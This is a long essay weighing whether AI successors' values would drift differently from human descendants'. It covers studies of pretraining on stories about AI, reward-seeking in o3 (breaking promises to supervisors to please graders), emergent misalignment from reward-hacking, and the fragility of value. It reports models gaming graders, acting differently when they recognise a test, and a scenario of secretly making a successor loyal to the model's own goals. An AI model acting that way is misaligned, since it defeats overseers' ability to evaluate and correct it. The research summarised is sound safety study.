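| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus stories of bad AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus stories of good AI | 9% | 6% |

The stories of good AI had by far the largest effect, which carried over to questions the stories did not cover. The stories of bad AI made little difference, possibly because ordinary text already contains so many of them.

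Tice and colleagues next gave all four models the same post-training. When also instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model first trained on text about good AI chose badly 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. So the effect of the early text survived post-training. Oddly, the model trained on extra stories of bad AI now did better than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to find and suppress in post-training. If so, a model can be trained on text about bad behaviour without becoming more inclined to it, which means that models don't simply copy the values in their training text.

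These results cover only a narrow kind of behaviour. The researchers designed the questions to measure how a model predicts an AI assistant would act, and a model could predict good conduct without caring about anything. Still, the results show that developers can move the starting point a long way with a small share of the training text. They also complicate the idea that AI systems inherit our values. These models partly picked up human opinions about machines, which people have often imagined as nothing like themselves.

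### Training for high scores

After pretraining, developers increasingly rely on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. The grader might be a person, another model, or a program that checks whether code runs. Such a program doesn't measure whether the model's approach was humanlike.

*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes two problems, reward-hacking and reward-seeking. Reward-hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. In a well-known example, an AI playing a boat game went in circles collecting points, without knowing that a reward existed. Reward-seeking means working out what will score well and acting on it. A reward-seeker may behave perfectly. For example, it might consider cheating on a coding test but write honest code because it expects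 the grader to notice.

An honest model and a reward-seeking one would write the same code, so ordinary tests can't tell them apart. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) addressed this by changing what models believed about their graders. They trained two copies of a model on made-up documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned that the grader rewards honesty while the leadership prefers finishing the task. Both copies then faced a task they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. Their conduct should follow their beliefs about the developers if the model aims to do what its developers want, and their beliefs about the grader if it seeks reward.

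The team used versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training:

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models also leaned increasingly towards the grader's supposed preferences on trivial style choices, such as the type of quotation mark. Their leanings changed comparatively little when the documents set two authorities other than the grader against each other. Training therefore seems to have made the models more responsive to graders in particular, not just more obedient to anyone they had read about.

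This experiment comes closest of any of these to measuring motives, because the two copies differed mainly in a belief and the researchers could see in which direction that belief changed their behavior. But the method can't distinguish a model that wants a grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants approval as a means of protecting some other goal, for example by avoiding changes to itself. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking, though only wanting approval for its own sake would be a value in the sense used here.

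Hanson could fairly point out that people seek rewards too, so a reward-seeking model has an ordinary human vice. Heylighen compares the problem with teachers who prepare pupils for an exam at the expense of understanding, and most employees think about what their manager will notice. But a student who works only for marks usually also wants friends, food and to be told the truth. Those wants come with being human, and they limit what the student will do for a mark. Nobody has shown that a reward-seeking model has comparable limits.

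The effect may also depend on the training run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, tried to replicate the finding on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. One failed replication on a different model doesn't overturn the results for o3, but it is a reason to doubt that every kind of reinforcement learning produces reward-seekers.

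### Why some traits spread

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, proposes a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make traits, including motives, more or less common during reinforcement learning. The framework is meant to let researchers compare and test arguments about how traits spread, which have mostly been qualitative. *Physics of RL*, for example, argues that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely.

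As a simplified example, suppose a model practises 1,000 tasks. If the tasks come from two kinds of environment, training has about 500 chances to strengthen a habit that suits only one kind. With 500 kinds, it has about two. The reward-seeking strategy "work out what the grader wants" can earn reward in all 1,000 tasks either way. In the toy model that *Physics of RL* studies, enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant by the end, even if it is very rare at the start.

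If real training works the same way, more varied training may not fix bad goals, although it has in simpler cases. One of Belrose and Pope's readers cited an experiment by Langosco and colleagues in which an AI learned a video game where a coin was always at the far right of the level. The AI learned to run right and ignored the coin when it was elsewhere. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training games was enough to fix this, because running right then lost points. A competent reward-seeker, however, loses no points when the tasks change, because it works out what each new grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues therefore doubt that more varied training alone would remove reward-seeking.

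Traits can also spread when no grader cares about them. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks such traits with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. In its simplest form, when offspring are just like their parents,

change in a trait's average = covariance of the trait with success ÷ average success.

Suppose a model writes 100 answers to a coding problem, 50 in a confident tone and 50 in a hesitant one. The grader checks only the code, and 30 of the confident answers and 20 of the hesitant ones pass. The covariance between confidence and success is 0.30 − (0.50 × 0.50) = 0.05 and the average success is 0.50, so the confident share is 0.05 ÷ 0.50, or 10 percentage points, higher among the answers that pass. Training only on those answers would make the model more confident, although nobody had asked for confidence. Yudkowsky and Soares expect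 AI systems to acquire unintended wants as by-products of training, and this is one way that could happen. The equation applies equally to kindness, though, so it gives no reason to expect the by-products to be bad.

Training a model in one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly more widely, which researchers call "emergent misalignment". *Trait Hitchhiking* cites a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, who found that learning to reward-hack can have this effect. Højmark and colleagues found something related when they compared gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, with a version that other researchers had trained to reward-hack. On average, the original model's behaviour shifted by 33 percentage points towards whatever it believed the grader preferred, while the reward-hacking version's shifted by 86 points. So training in a particular kind of cheating went along with a much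 more general tendency to cater to graders.

Developers can reduce the wider damage by telling the model during training that the cheating is acceptable in that setting, a method called "inoculation prompting". Højmark and colleagues report that it helps only partly. Even a partial effect suggests that what a model learns from an act depends on how it interprets the act. A person who breaks a rule with permission doesn't usually conclude that they are a rule-breaker, and a model trained on human writing may have picked up a similar pattern.

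A model's behavior before reinforcement learning also affects which values it ends up with. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a "rich-get-richer" process, in which training can strengthen only what a model already does. If two strategies score equally well but the model starts by using one of them nine times out of ten, that one gets nine times as many chances to be reinforced. This is a reason to think that values learned from human text could persist through training and shape later ones. The argument is weaker when a rare strategy scores better than the common one.

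### Motives in more capable systems

*Unfalsifiable Stories of Doom* criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares for offering no theory that data could refute. The experiments on current models partly answer this criticism, because they could have found no sign that the models cared about anything except what their developers intended. But Yudkowsky and Soares's main prediction is about far more capable systems, and nobody can test it directly yet.

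Højmark and colleagues give one reason why a model's good conduct might not last. A model that wants approval has nothing to aim at when no grader is present, and its behaviour may then have little to do with what its developers want. A model that sought approval only to protect some other goal would have no reason to keep behaving well once graders lost their power over it. The researchers also found that models sometimes recognised a test of reward-seeking and chose the answer they thought would look good. So as a model gets better at recognising evaluations, researchers may learn less from them about its motives.

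Belrose and Pope see less cause for alarm, because they doubt that trained systems have a single goal that more intelligence would lead them to pursue more ruthlessly. They imagine a hospital computer that asks a language model for several surgical plans and picks the one least likely to lead to a lawsuit. They argue that asking for vastly more plans would produce a silly one that happens to score well, such as having staff clean the operating theatre for ever and never operate, rather than a plan to blackmail the hospital's administrator. The argument is convincing for a system that only ranks suggestions, but less so for systems that plan for themselves. Late versions of o3, for example, sometimes reasoned explicitly about their graders before deciding what to do.

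A model might also have several motives that take over in different situations. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, suggests describing models as collections of computations that influence their actions and can gain or lose influence in training. Højmark and colleagues think a model might rely on simple rules about pleasing users when in ordinary conversation, and reason about graders when a task looks like its training. Such a model would be fairly humanlike in one setting and much less so in the other.

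If a model like that became far more capable and examined its own goals, it would have to settle conflicts between these patterns. It might treat the patterns it learned from human writing as its real values and its interest in graders as a bad habit, or the other way round. Human descendants who edited their own minds would face a similar choice, but among motives that began in human beings.

The choice would matter most when a system helped to build its replacement. In one scenario that Tice and colleagues gave their models, the model has to design its successor and can either pass on the goals its developers wrote down or secretly make the successor loyal to the model's own goals. A system that took the second option would preserve whatever goals its training had given it, including any its developers had failed to notice.

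## Whether speed, selection and inheritance treat the two alike

An AI system that designs its own successor is doing roughly what parents do, but it might take only a week. Many people think this speed sets AI successors apart from human descendants, including some who told Hanson so after accepting his summary of Yudkowsky and Soares. Hanson replied in his 2025 review that he wasn't sure why he should care about clock time "relative to the rates of events experienced by key creatures". A mind that thinks a thousand times faster than ours experiences about a thousand years of events in one of our years, so even a large change in its values over that year might be slow by its own standards.

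Scott Aaronson thinks the rate of change matters most. In Lantz's paraphrase, he told Hanson that people can accept each generation changing by 1 per cent, even if the changes add up to a very different future. An abrupt takeover worries them much more, partly because they would have less chance to influence whatever replaces them. He compared such a takeover to an alien invasion, or to *Homo sapiens* meeting an earlier human species, interbreeding with it a little and mostly wiping it out.

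### The same change in ten years or ten thousand

A made-up case based on Aaronson's 1 per cent shows where the two views part. Suppose each generation keeps 99 per cent of the values of the one before, and lost values never come back. If a generation takes 25 years, there are 400 generations in 10,000 years, and the share of the original values that survives is

0.99⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.018,

or about 1.8 per cent. Now suppose that an AI lineage goes through 400 generations in ten years, with a new version about every nine days. It ends up just as far from its starting point, by steps of the same size. If each version also lives through as much as a human generation does, the two histories are the same by Hanson's measure.

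The slow and fast histories are very different for the people alive at the time. In the slow history, someone who lives for 75 years sees about 3 per cent of the original values disappear. In the fast one, a child who is five at the start sees 98 per cent of them disappear by the age of fifteen. Hanson's argument therefore depends on which creatures count as "key".

Mowshowitz noticed a similar ambiguity. When Hanson said that change wouldn't happen faster than "we" can adapt, Mowshowitz asked who "we" were, and Hanson said the dominant actors in the economy. If those actors are AI systems, change could be slow enough for them to adapt to but far too fast for us. Hanson was relaxed about this because growth has sped up enormously before. By his figures, the economy was doubling every 250,000 years 20 millennia ago, every thousand years a few centuries ago, and roughly every 15 years now.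 He thought we would still be adapting if it doubled every year. Mowshowitz thought people were barely coping with the current rate.

Hanson himself gave a reason to care about speed in an earlier comment on “Intelligence Explosion” (2012). He argued that if change speeds up while lifespans stay constant or lengthen, each person will see more change in a lifetime, and older generations will have to live beside younger, more powerful ones whose values they dislike. On this view, change per lifetime is what matters, and it could be high in either lineage. If people lived for 10,000 years, they would lose 98 per cent of the values they grew up with even in the slow history.

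That is a danger to people who live through the change, but it doesn't show that a fast change ends in worse values. In the example, 1.8 per cent of the original values survive either way. Aaronson's point about influence is a better reason to think speed affects the outcome. In the slow history, each generation has decades to teach its children, argue with them and write laws for them. In the fast one, each AI version may influence the next, but humans have only nine days to examine a version before another replaces it. They would probably miss faults they could have found and corrected in 25 years.

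When Grace suggested delaying change to gain more control over future values, Hanson said a delay was unlikely to make a difference in the long run. He pointed out that if people in 1960 had thought about computers for 20 years before building any, they probably wouldn't have come up with much. This is a good objection to thinking without experiments, but people could use a delay to study AI systems they had already built. They might also learn to judge which changes in values they would endorse on reflection, and even a thousand years would be a short delay for a civilisation that might last for billions.

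Mowshowitz wanted a period like this for research. Hanson said that using the results would require some form of global government, which people have little experience with and which carries "enormous perils". Mowshowitz broadly agreed, but preferred those dangers to an AI that destroys everything good about the universe.

The size of each step matters too. If an AI lineage lost 98 per cent of its original values in a single redesign, there would be no intermediate versions to pass anything on. Aaronson used his own life to show why such links matter to people. He has little in common with himself at two, but he can identify with himself at 30, who could identify with himself at 20, and so on back. Hanson replied that AI change will be continuous too, with each version not that different from the last. Aaronson said people worry about AI systems improving themselves because that seems to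 break the chain. Small design changes may not preserve it, because training a model to cheat in one narrow way can change its behaviour much more widely.

A human lineage could also change quickly. Brain emulations that ran a thousand times faster than biological brains would fit 10,000 years of experience, and 400 generations, into ten years. So speed alone makes a difference of degree. The two lineages may still change at very different speeds for a while. Hanson expects human culture to speed up as well, and in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* he considered a future in which a decade brings as much cultural change as a thousand years does now. He also wrote in Quillette in 2023 that AI was "at least decades" from being able to replace humans on most job tasks. That now looks much too slow for software work, because AI systems can often do programming jobs that would take a skilled person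 a day or longer. If AI systems take over most work before human culture speeds up, their values could change quickly while ours still change at about the present rate.

### Competition and legacies

Hanson told Grace that his most confident prediction was that "our descendants will be adaptive to their circumstances". If competition is strong and only one set of values can win, human descendants and AI successors in the same circumstances would both end up with that set. Hanson accepts this, and told Mowshowitz that when evolutionary pressures are simple and strong enough to have a unique answer, evolution will produce that answer wherever it starts.

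But the two lineages may face different circumstances. A population that raises children for many years needs adults willing to look after them, while an AI system that can copy itself in minutes does not. Strong selection could therefore preserve something like parental love in biological posthumans and remove it from AI systems. Under such selection, the way a mind reproduces may affect its values more than its ancestry does. Brain emulations, for example, have a human origin but can copy themselves, so they would face much the same pressures as AI systems.

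It also matters who does the selecting. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum's repost of Hanson's review, Vasco Grilo quoted Maarten Boudry's essay *The Selfish Machine*, which compares AI development with dog breeding. Dogs evolve because they vary, inherit traits and leave different numbers of offspring, but breeders decide which dogs mate and have mostly wanted friendly ones. Boudry calls animals domesticated if humans control their reproduction and feral if they escape that control. By this standard, AI systems are still domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop and release.

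Nobody controls human reproduction in this way, so our own lineage has always lacked a safeguard that the AI lineage starts with. The safeguard is limited, because developers can select only for what they can observe, and a system may behave well for reasons they wouldn't like. The AI lineage would lose it if AI systems began to build and release their own successors without human approval.

Hanson doesn't think competition determines everything. Cities stay where they are for historical reasons, and people keep using human and computer languages that became standards long ago. He infers that evolution has many stable outcomes and that a society's history decides which one it reaches. He calls the features that survive this way legacies. He also points to the variety of life on Earth, where someone who knew only about the sunlight and nutrients might have expected a single best organism to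 float on the water and crowd out all the others. He expects a larger economy to support more variety and therefore more legacies.

Mowshowitz expected stronger optimisation to make things more alike. He pointed out that variety falls sharply where humans have settled and reshaped the land for their own purposes. Hanson replied that human needs are simple, so people promote whatever is useful to them at the expense of the rest. That explanation is not very reassuring, because AI successors might have simple needs too.

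They also discussed whether competition would eliminate leisure. Mowshowitz said people have slack, meaning time and energy they don't have to use efficiently, partly because they happen to have a surplus. Hanson thought a lot of play is necessary for work because people experiment and explore through it. If he is right, competition would tend to preserve something like play in both lineages, even if nobody tried to pass it on.

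Hanson also uses legacies to explain how AI systems could keep features that competition doesn't require. He suggested to Mowshowitz that these systems could inherit and perpetuate some of our key choices, such as the one between democracy and autocracy. Mowshowitz answered, "We don't know how to do that." He thought Hanson had given a strong argument for working out which legacies people care about and trying to lock them in. Hanson warned that locking them in too early can hold back growth, and that places that allow change out-compete places that don't.

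Hanson's examples give some support to Mowshowitz's doubt. A language survives partly because a person who abandons it alone can no longer talk to the neighbours. Honest dealing might survive for a similar reason if traders refuse to do business with cheats. But AI systems could lose their taste for music one at a time without being shut out of anything in this way. So conventions that help agents deal with one another seem more likely to become legacies than the things people want for their own sake. An AI civilisation might keep English and contract law long after it had lost interest in friendship. Human descendants could lose interest in friendship too, but as long as their brains were roughly human, they would have a source of that interest that doesn't depend on convention.

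### Where goals might come to rest

Legacies are one example of a more general idea. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, pictures an AI system's goal as a point that can move through the space of all possible goals and asks, following Stuart Armstrong, how many places it could settle in. Häggström discusses only superintelligent AI, but the same question applies to the values of a human lineage.

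Häggström suggests that if the orthogonality thesis is right, most goals could be stable once an AI system has them. A system that wants paperclips would use that goal to judge whether to care about ecosystems instead, and it would refuse because switching would normally mean fewer paperclips. Häggström allows for exceptions. A more powerful AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip unless the first AI adopts the more powerful one's goal, and promise to maintain 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The first AI would then change its goal to get more paperclips.

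Without bargains of that kind, an AI lineage could keep the values that training gave it. Human values would probably keep changing because, in Häggström's view, humans lack clear insight into their final goals, if they have any, which makes them easier for social and cultural forces to influence. The two lineages would then differ in kind in how their values develop. But an AI lineage whose values settled near present human ones could stay closer to them than our descendants would.

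At the other extreme, there might be only one resting point. Häggström's example is a world with objective moral truths that every sufficiently intelligent agent can discover and then feels compelled to act on. He is sceptical that all of this is true. If it were, and human descendants also became intelligent enough, both lineages would reach the same goal and differ only in how long they took. That goal might not be good for humans. Häggström cites a possibility that Bostrom raised, in which morality requires a superintelligence to turn as much matter as it can into whatever feels the most pleasure. Human brains are very inefficient at this, so the AI would use their atoms to make something that feels more pleasure.

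There could also be several resting points, each attracting goals from the region around it. Suppose values lie on a line from 0 to 100, with resting points at 20 and 80, and each lineage moves towards the nearer one. Two lineages that start 40 units apart, at 5 and 45, both end at 20, while two that start only 4 units apart, at 48 and 52, end 60 units apart.

In a world like that, Hanson could be right that AI systems will start close to us but wrong that they will stay comparable. His critics could be wrong to expect a system that starts out strange to stay strange. The difference would be one of degree if the human and AI lineages ended at the same point, but it could be one of kind if the AI lineage settled somewhere no human lineage would go. Häggström thinks the main task of AI alignment would then be to work out which resting points are desirable and to start AI systems where they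 will move towards one of them.

If values have no resting points, they will keep changing forever, which is closest to Hanson's view of drift. The process would be much the same in both lineages, though biology might still keep posthuman values within a narrower range.

### Copying values exactly

A computer can copy an AI system perfectly, whereas parents can't copy their values into their children. If AI systems could also guarantee that every successor shared their values, values would stop drifting in the AI lineage but continue to drift in the human one.

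Hanson concedes part of this difference. He wrote in 2012 that conflict between generations depends little on whether AI causes the change, but that complete control over the values of descendants seems to require AI. He called people who would attempt such control "value totalitarians" and doubted that they could succeed. He thought they would need AI systems with a transparent design to come early and work efficiently. They would also need either every team to agree to use good values, or the first successful team to use them and then stop all the others.

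A perfect copy is no more capable than the original, so to get a more capable successor, an AI system has to change something and then make sure that its values survived the change. That might be easy for a system that stored its goals in a separate part, because it could leave that part alone and replace the parts that predict and plan. Current models don't have such a part, so a system like them would face the same problem that human developers face now. So would a system with goals we would hate, since it too would want its successors to share its goals.

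Even a very accurate method might not preserve the original values, because AI lineages could have so many generations. If each version kept 99.99 per cent of the previous version's values, 96 per cent of the original values would remain after 400 generations. After 40,000 generations only 1.8 per cent would remain, the same as for the human lineage that lost 1 per cent at each of 400 steps. With a new version every nine days, the AI lineage would reach 40,000 generations in about a thousand years.

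Competition could also put AI systems that copy their values carefully at a disadvantage. Suppose one group of AI systems spends a year checking the values of each new version, while a rival group releases its versions immediately. The rivals will get more capable successors sooner and may take most of the resources, even if those successors no longer want what their makers wanted. The careful group could decide to skip the checks too, and return to pursuing its own values after it has won. But this works only if its values survive until then, and it would no longer be checking whether they do. A group that is happy for any successor to hold power can skip the checks without this risk.

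Colonies offer a rough parallel from human history. Many eventually broke away from the countries that founded them, but some became very powerful and gave those countries a lasting influence that more cautious countries never had. If AI systems face similar incentives, the most successful lineages may be those that copy their values fairly well but not perfectly. Their values would then keep drifting as ours do, and the difference between them and posthuman descendants would again be one of degree. A civilisation permanently devoted to paperclips would also become less likely, because minds that insisted on perfect copies would tend to lose to those that did not.

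This argument is much weaker if a single AI system or coalition gains control of everything. With no outside rivals to overtake it, it could take as long as it liked to check each successor, or decide not to build any. It might still face competition among its own parts, and it could stagnate if it suppressed that competition completely.

Hanson told Mowshowitz that creatures whose values could never change would be "greatly impoverished" and less able to grow into interesting new things. A commenter on his 2025 review defends deliberate control by comparing values to an engine's design. Random changes to the blueprint will ruin the engine, but someone who understands it can make changes without ruining it. The commenter argues that fun will likewise survive if creatures who love fun choose to make others who love it, but not if they leave this to chance. That advice applies to human descendants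 as much as to AI systems, and emulations, which are also software, could follow it with the same tools.

Exact copying would preserve whatever values a lineage held when the copying began, and would make any earlier losses permanent. An AI lineage that lost 1 per cent of its remaining values in each generation would keep about 90 per cent of its original values if it began exact copying after ten generations, but less than 2 per cent if it began after 400.

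## Whether small differences in values matter as much as large ones

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that a future optimised for values slightly different from ours could be nearly worthless by our standards, a claim known as the fragility of value. By contrast, if we measure divergence by the share of original values that a lineage keeps, the measure suggests that losing 1 per cent of them makes the future about 1 per cent worse. If Yudkowsky is right, human descendants could stay much closer to our values than AI successors do and still produce a future that is hardly any better.

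### Futures with one thing missing

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky describes three minds that each have almost all of our values but lack one. A mind without boredom finds the best experience it can and replays it forever. A second mind wants the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real, so it feels that it has made discoveries and helped friends without doing either. The third makes real discoveries but doesn't value conscious experience, so no conscious being is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky admits he doesn't quite know whether this third mind is possible.

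Yudkowsky argues that a clever mind would not necessarily get bored. Trying new things is useful, but a mind trying to maximize something needs only limited exploration, after which it does best by repeating the best option it has found. Humans go on wanting novelty because evolution happened to make us want it for its own sake.

Like Soares, Yudkowsky would welcome a galaxy full of beings whose pleasures he couldn't understand, but he regards the love of variety as a human value. He thinks a strange and wonderful future will come about only if someone who wants it helps shape it.

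Yudkowsky also says that more than one kind of loss could destroy all value by itself, though not every loss would. At other times he seems to go further. Carlsmith quotes a passage in which Yudkowsky imagines an exact 1,000-byte description of worthwhile happiness and claims that the value an AI creates "falls off rapidly" as the description mutates.

In *Better Futures*, an essay series partly written with Fin Moorhouse, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) suggests that the value of the future may be a product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. Losing just one of them could then remove most of the future's value. Suppose a future scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 on six factors, where 1 is the best possible score. The average is 0.78, but the product is only 0.02 because of the one very low score.

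Small losses do much less harm in this model. If all six scores were 0.95, the product would be about 0.74. The model therefore supports Yudkowsky's three examples, in which one factor falls to zero or close to it, better than it supports a general fear of slight changes. But small losses compound, so a future that scored 0.95 on each of a hundred factors would have less than 1 per cent of the possible value. Nobody knows how many factors there are, or whether they multiply.

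### Goals that part company at the extremes

Carlsmith says the closest thing he has seen to a formal argument for fragility is "extremal Goodhart", a version of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes a worse guide once people start to aim at it. Two goals that agree about ordinary options may disagree across the much larger range that a powerful optimiser searches, which includes very strange options. If the agreement breaks down completely, the future that scores highest on one goal can be expected to score about as well on the other as a random arrangement of matter, which Yudkowsky thinks is worth close to nothing.

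Moral theories also seem to agree on familiar cases and diverge on extreme ones. Carlsmith quotes Scott Alexander's comparison with train lines that share a track across a city and then split towards opposite ends of the map. Nearly all moral views approve of giving to charity and condemn stealing from the poor, since people developed those views with such cases in mind. Alexander suggests that, at the extremes, a utilitarian would fill the universe with rats on heroin, and a religious believer would have everyone sing hymns inside giant cubes of semi-precious stone.

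These examples show that goals can separate, but not how much value is lost when they do. A made-up example helps here. Suppose you choose the best of 1,000 options, whose value to you follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Your choice will be worth about 3.2 on average. Now suppose that someone else chooses, using a goal whose scores are also normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.9 with yours. On average,

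value to you = correlation × value of your own best choice,

so you get 0.9 × 3.2, or about 2.9. With a correlation of 0.3, you get about 1.0. In both cases you do better than with a random option, and a wider search helps you further.

Rare but very large errors change this. Suppose another goal agrees with yours perfectly, except that it gives one option in 10,000 a score between 10 and 20, unrelated to its value to you. The correlation across all options is still about 0.99. But any search that includes a wrongly scored option will choose one, and on average that option will be worth nothing to you.

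| Options searched | You choose | Correlation 0.9, no faults | Correlation 0.3, no faults | Correlation 0.99, rare faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 3.5 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 100,000 | 4.4 | 3.9 | 1.3 | 0.0 |

The faults in this example make the errors heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common than they would be on a bell curve. Fragility therefore depends less on how well two goals agree overall than on how large their rare disagreements are. A small difference in goals leads to only a small difference in results when the errors follow a bell curve, but with heavy-tailed errors, a goal that looks almost identical to ours can produce worse results than one that is clearly different.

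Testing ordinary cases won't reveal which kind of error a goal has. In the example, someone who checked 1,000 options would have about a 90 per cent chance of finding no faults. Having brains like ours might help human descendants avoid such errors. If they overrate the same strange options we do, their goals still agree with ours about those options, so there is no error of the relevant kind. An AI system trained on human writing might match our judgements about cases people have discussed and depart from them elsewhere. But human descendants could gradually lose their advantage if they redesigned their brains.

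How hard a system optimises also matters. In *Value fragility and AI takeover* (2024), Carlsmith worries that people are too quick to accept that value is fragile because they imagine AI systems whose goal is to make paperclips, which is very different from our goals. Even weak optimisation for paperclips creates very little that people value. He suggests imagining instead an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has slightly odd concepts of each. It's much less clear how hard such a system would have to optimise before its actions differed radically from those of an AI with the right concepts.

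### Carlsmith's deeper atheism

Extremal Goodhart, as usually stated, applies to any difference in values, however small. In *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024), Carlsmith asks what would happen if people applied it to one another. "Atheism" here means a refusal to trust anyone else with control of the future.

He begins with some of his friends, who think it would be fine to repeat the best experience for ever, or to live in a machine that supplies pleasant illusions. By the standard of Yudkowsky's examples, these friends would destroy all value if they ran the universe, unless reflection changed their minds. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, have a lot in common with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians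 would prefer it empty. Classical utilitarians might also disagree with each other about exactly which kind of pleasure is best.

Carlsmith agrees that humans share bodies, genes and ways of thinking, but says nobody has shown that these similarities are enough to keep human values from diverging. He also doubts that the usual explanations of why AI systems would go wrong apply only to AI. Nate Soares expects the first advanced AI to have many conflicting parts and its eventual goals to depend on how it resolves those conflicts, but human minds have conflicting parts too. Yudkowsky argues that contact with reality corrects a mind's false beliefs but not its goals, so a mind that reflects on its goals could end up with any of many different goals. If there are no objective moral facts, that is equally true of people.

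The same reasoning applies to posthuman descendants, whose values will surely differ at least slightly from ours, and even to your own future self. Reading a book, falling in love or getting indigestion might permanently alter your values, if only a little. Carlsmith imagines someone who concludes from this that the only hope for the future is to become dictator immediately, before their own values change.

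If any difference in values is enough to make a future nearly worthless, then every difference of degree amounts to a difference of kind. A future shaped by the values of AI successors, posthumans, your neighbours or yourself next year would be nearly worthless, however close those values were to your present ones. Critics could then no longer use the fragility of value to single out AI successors, which is close to Hanson's complaint that such arguments prove too much.

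Carlsmith doesn't hold this view himself, and says that Yudkowsky doesn't either. He uses it to put pressure on a set of assumptions that many people who worry about AI share:

- Nearly all sufficiently clever agents will seek power.
- Something will optimise the future extremely hard.
- Slightly different goals come apart under that much optimisation.
- Nothing beyond consistency and its starting point guides an agent's reflection on its values.

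Anyone who accepts all four has to weaken one, or add some fact about humans, to avoid distrusting everyone. Carlsmith doesn't think this is necessarily difficult. He expects that a great many humans, if they controlled the future, would make it far better than one full of paperclips. In *Value fragility and AI takeover*, he adds that he wouldn't be surprised if the ideal futures of various other people were "pretty great" by his own reflective standards.

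These are hunches, and he says he hasn't examined the question in depth. If they are right, though, the reason matters. Something particular to humans might protect us from one another's errors, which would favour posthumans over AI. Or moderate differences in values might do less damage than people fear, which would be good news about some AI systems as well.

### Missing values and weaker ones

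According to Carlsmith, Katja Grace has pointed out that Yudkowsky's examples of "slightly different" values are unusual because each removes a whole value. A civilisation that cared 5 per cent less about novelty than we do might repeat itself a little more often, but it would still write new songs.

This reply is strongest for descendants with ordinary human brains. Selection on existing variation tends to strengthen or weaken inherited motives, as it did in Belyaev's foxes, rather than delete them. The reply is weaker for posthumans who edit themselves, because they could delete a motive entirely. The parents who removed jealousy from their children, and the grandchildren who then saw no reason to keep grief, would be making changes of the kind Yudkowsky fears.

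For AI systems, a lot depends on what training leaves out. Grace's point would apply as much to a system that had learned some version of every human value, but with the wrong strengths, as to a human descendant. But a system with no conscious experience, and no wish for anyone else to have any, would be one of Yudkowsky's own examples. Posthumans are more likely to keep consciousness for a long time because they start with it, though Assadi's scenario of competing digital minds shows how they might lose it too.

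### Agreement on reflection

Carlsmith separates the question of whether reflection might lead people with different values to want the same things from the question of whether values are fragile, meaning that slightly different final goals lead to terrible results. Values could be fragile even if most people's reflection ends at exactly the same goal. It could also be that people always end up with different goals, but the differences do little harm. His best guess is that slightly different versions of the same person would often reach the same values.

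MacAskill and Moorhouse are more doubtful about agreement among people in general. They compare moral reflection to walking. Two people who start at the same spot and walk ten metres in any direction will still be close together, but if they walk a hundred miles, even a slight difference in direction will take them far apart. They model this as a random walk, which assumes that nothing draws people back towards shared conclusions, and that assumption is what is in dispute.

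MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that broad agreement might not be enough. Even if everyone became a classical utilitarian, people would still have to agree on which experiences are best and which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. The number of possible experiences may be enormous, and many may be ones no human has ever had. If no objective fact determines which are best, MacAskill and Moorhouse see no reason for people to pick the same ones. Some people might also decline to act on the conclusions they reach through reflection.

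Whether convergence would favour posthumans depends on how close two minds have to start:

| If agreement on reflection... | Posthuman descendants | AI successors |
|---|---|---|
| happens from almost any starting point | Agree with us | Agree with us |
| needs a fairly close starting point | Probably agree if they reflect before drifting far | Agree only if training starts them close enough |
| hardly ever happens | Disagree with us | Disagree with us |

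Only the middle row gives posthumans an advantage, and that advantage depends on when they reflect. A society that reflected carefully within the next few centuries would start from human values, but one that waited a hundred thousand years might start from something very different. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect people to use AI advisers with different training and personalities, and perhaps to modify themselves in different directions. Either could cause people who began with similar values to diverge.

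### Values that need only so much

Fragility is most frightening when an agent always wants more. Some values saturate, which means that extra resources eventually add almost nothing to them. As a simple illustration, suppose a population gets

value = *g* ÷ (*g* + 1)

from owning *g* galaxies, where 1 is the most it could ever get. With 99 galaxies it has 99 per cent of everything it could want. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the number of galaxies that a civilisation starting from Earth could affect at about 20 billion, so this population could leave nearly all of them to others at very little cost. Its own galaxies might look worthless to us, but that would hardly matter.

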